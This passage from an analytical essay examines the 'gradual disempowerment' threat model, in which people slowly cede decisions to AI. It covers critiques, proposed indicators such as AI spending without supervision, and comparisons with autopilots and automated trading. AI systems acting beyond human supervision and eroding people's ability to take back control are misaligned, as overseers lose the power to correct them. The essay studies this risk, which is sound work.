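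A critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really shared their aims might get them more of what they want. The reply also argues that people will still own the capital and receive the income from it, even if their labour is worth nothing. It considers extreme concentration of power among a few people much more likely than a loss of power by everyone. That outcome would also be bad for most people, but the remedy would be to restrain particular owners and officials rather than AI in general.

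The reply's most relevant point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. This is true only if people notice the problem in time and still have the power to act. Chan and colleagues' warning about lagging measures applies to the first condition. The lending example shows why the second matters. A regulator could order banks to bring back human checks, but the order would achieve little for years if the banks had stopped training loan officers.

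Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also resist, organise and change the rules, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Small examples of this opposition already exist, such as eBay's ban on outside shopping agents and AI companies' joint letter on pacing development. But Jedlička expects conflict to make the future less predictable, not necessarily safer, so the objection doesn't show that institutions will stay in control.

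Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI spends without supervision. Surveys give no reliable figure for major decisions, and the unsupervised spending that outsiders can count is tiny, so there is little sign so far of the advanced stages they describe. The early stages, in which firms remove approvals that slow them down, are easy to find in software.

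### Autopilots and automated trading

A good indicator should not flag every machine that makes decisions alone. An autopilot makes nearly all the small steering decisions on a long flight, but aviation passes most of the six tests. Regulators certify autopilots before airlines use them, pilots can switch them off at once, and authorities can ground a type of aircraft after an accident. Kapoor and Narayanan note that regulators have held AI in aviation to existing safety standards instead of lowering them.

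Testing whether people can take back delegated decisions identifies a real weakness. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of automation could erode their skills. An indicator based only on the share of decisions delegated would have treated every flight as a problem and missed the risk to pilots' skills.

Automated trading is a harder case for both sides. Programs that trade in fractions of a second displaced many of the people who once placed orders by hand, much as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Yet people still set the programs' goals and limits, and firms pay for their programs' mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a rival took over the firm the following year. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that poorly controlled automation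 is bad for business.

Trading firms adopted automated trading before the controls were in place. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares only afterwards, in June. The indicators for reliability and defaults would probably have given a warning before the crash, and that warning would have been justified.

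Trading therefore shows that people can keep control without approving each decision, but also that they may add the controls only after a crash. Kulveit and colleagues count trading among the few areas where people have already delegated choices. They worry about what happens when most areas follow, so they don't regard trading as a counterexample.

Aviation and share trading also have regulators with the power to stop automated systems. Many businesses that use agents have no such regulator. Even for banks, Bodkin and colleagues point out that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of scope when they revised their guidance on managing model risk in 2026.
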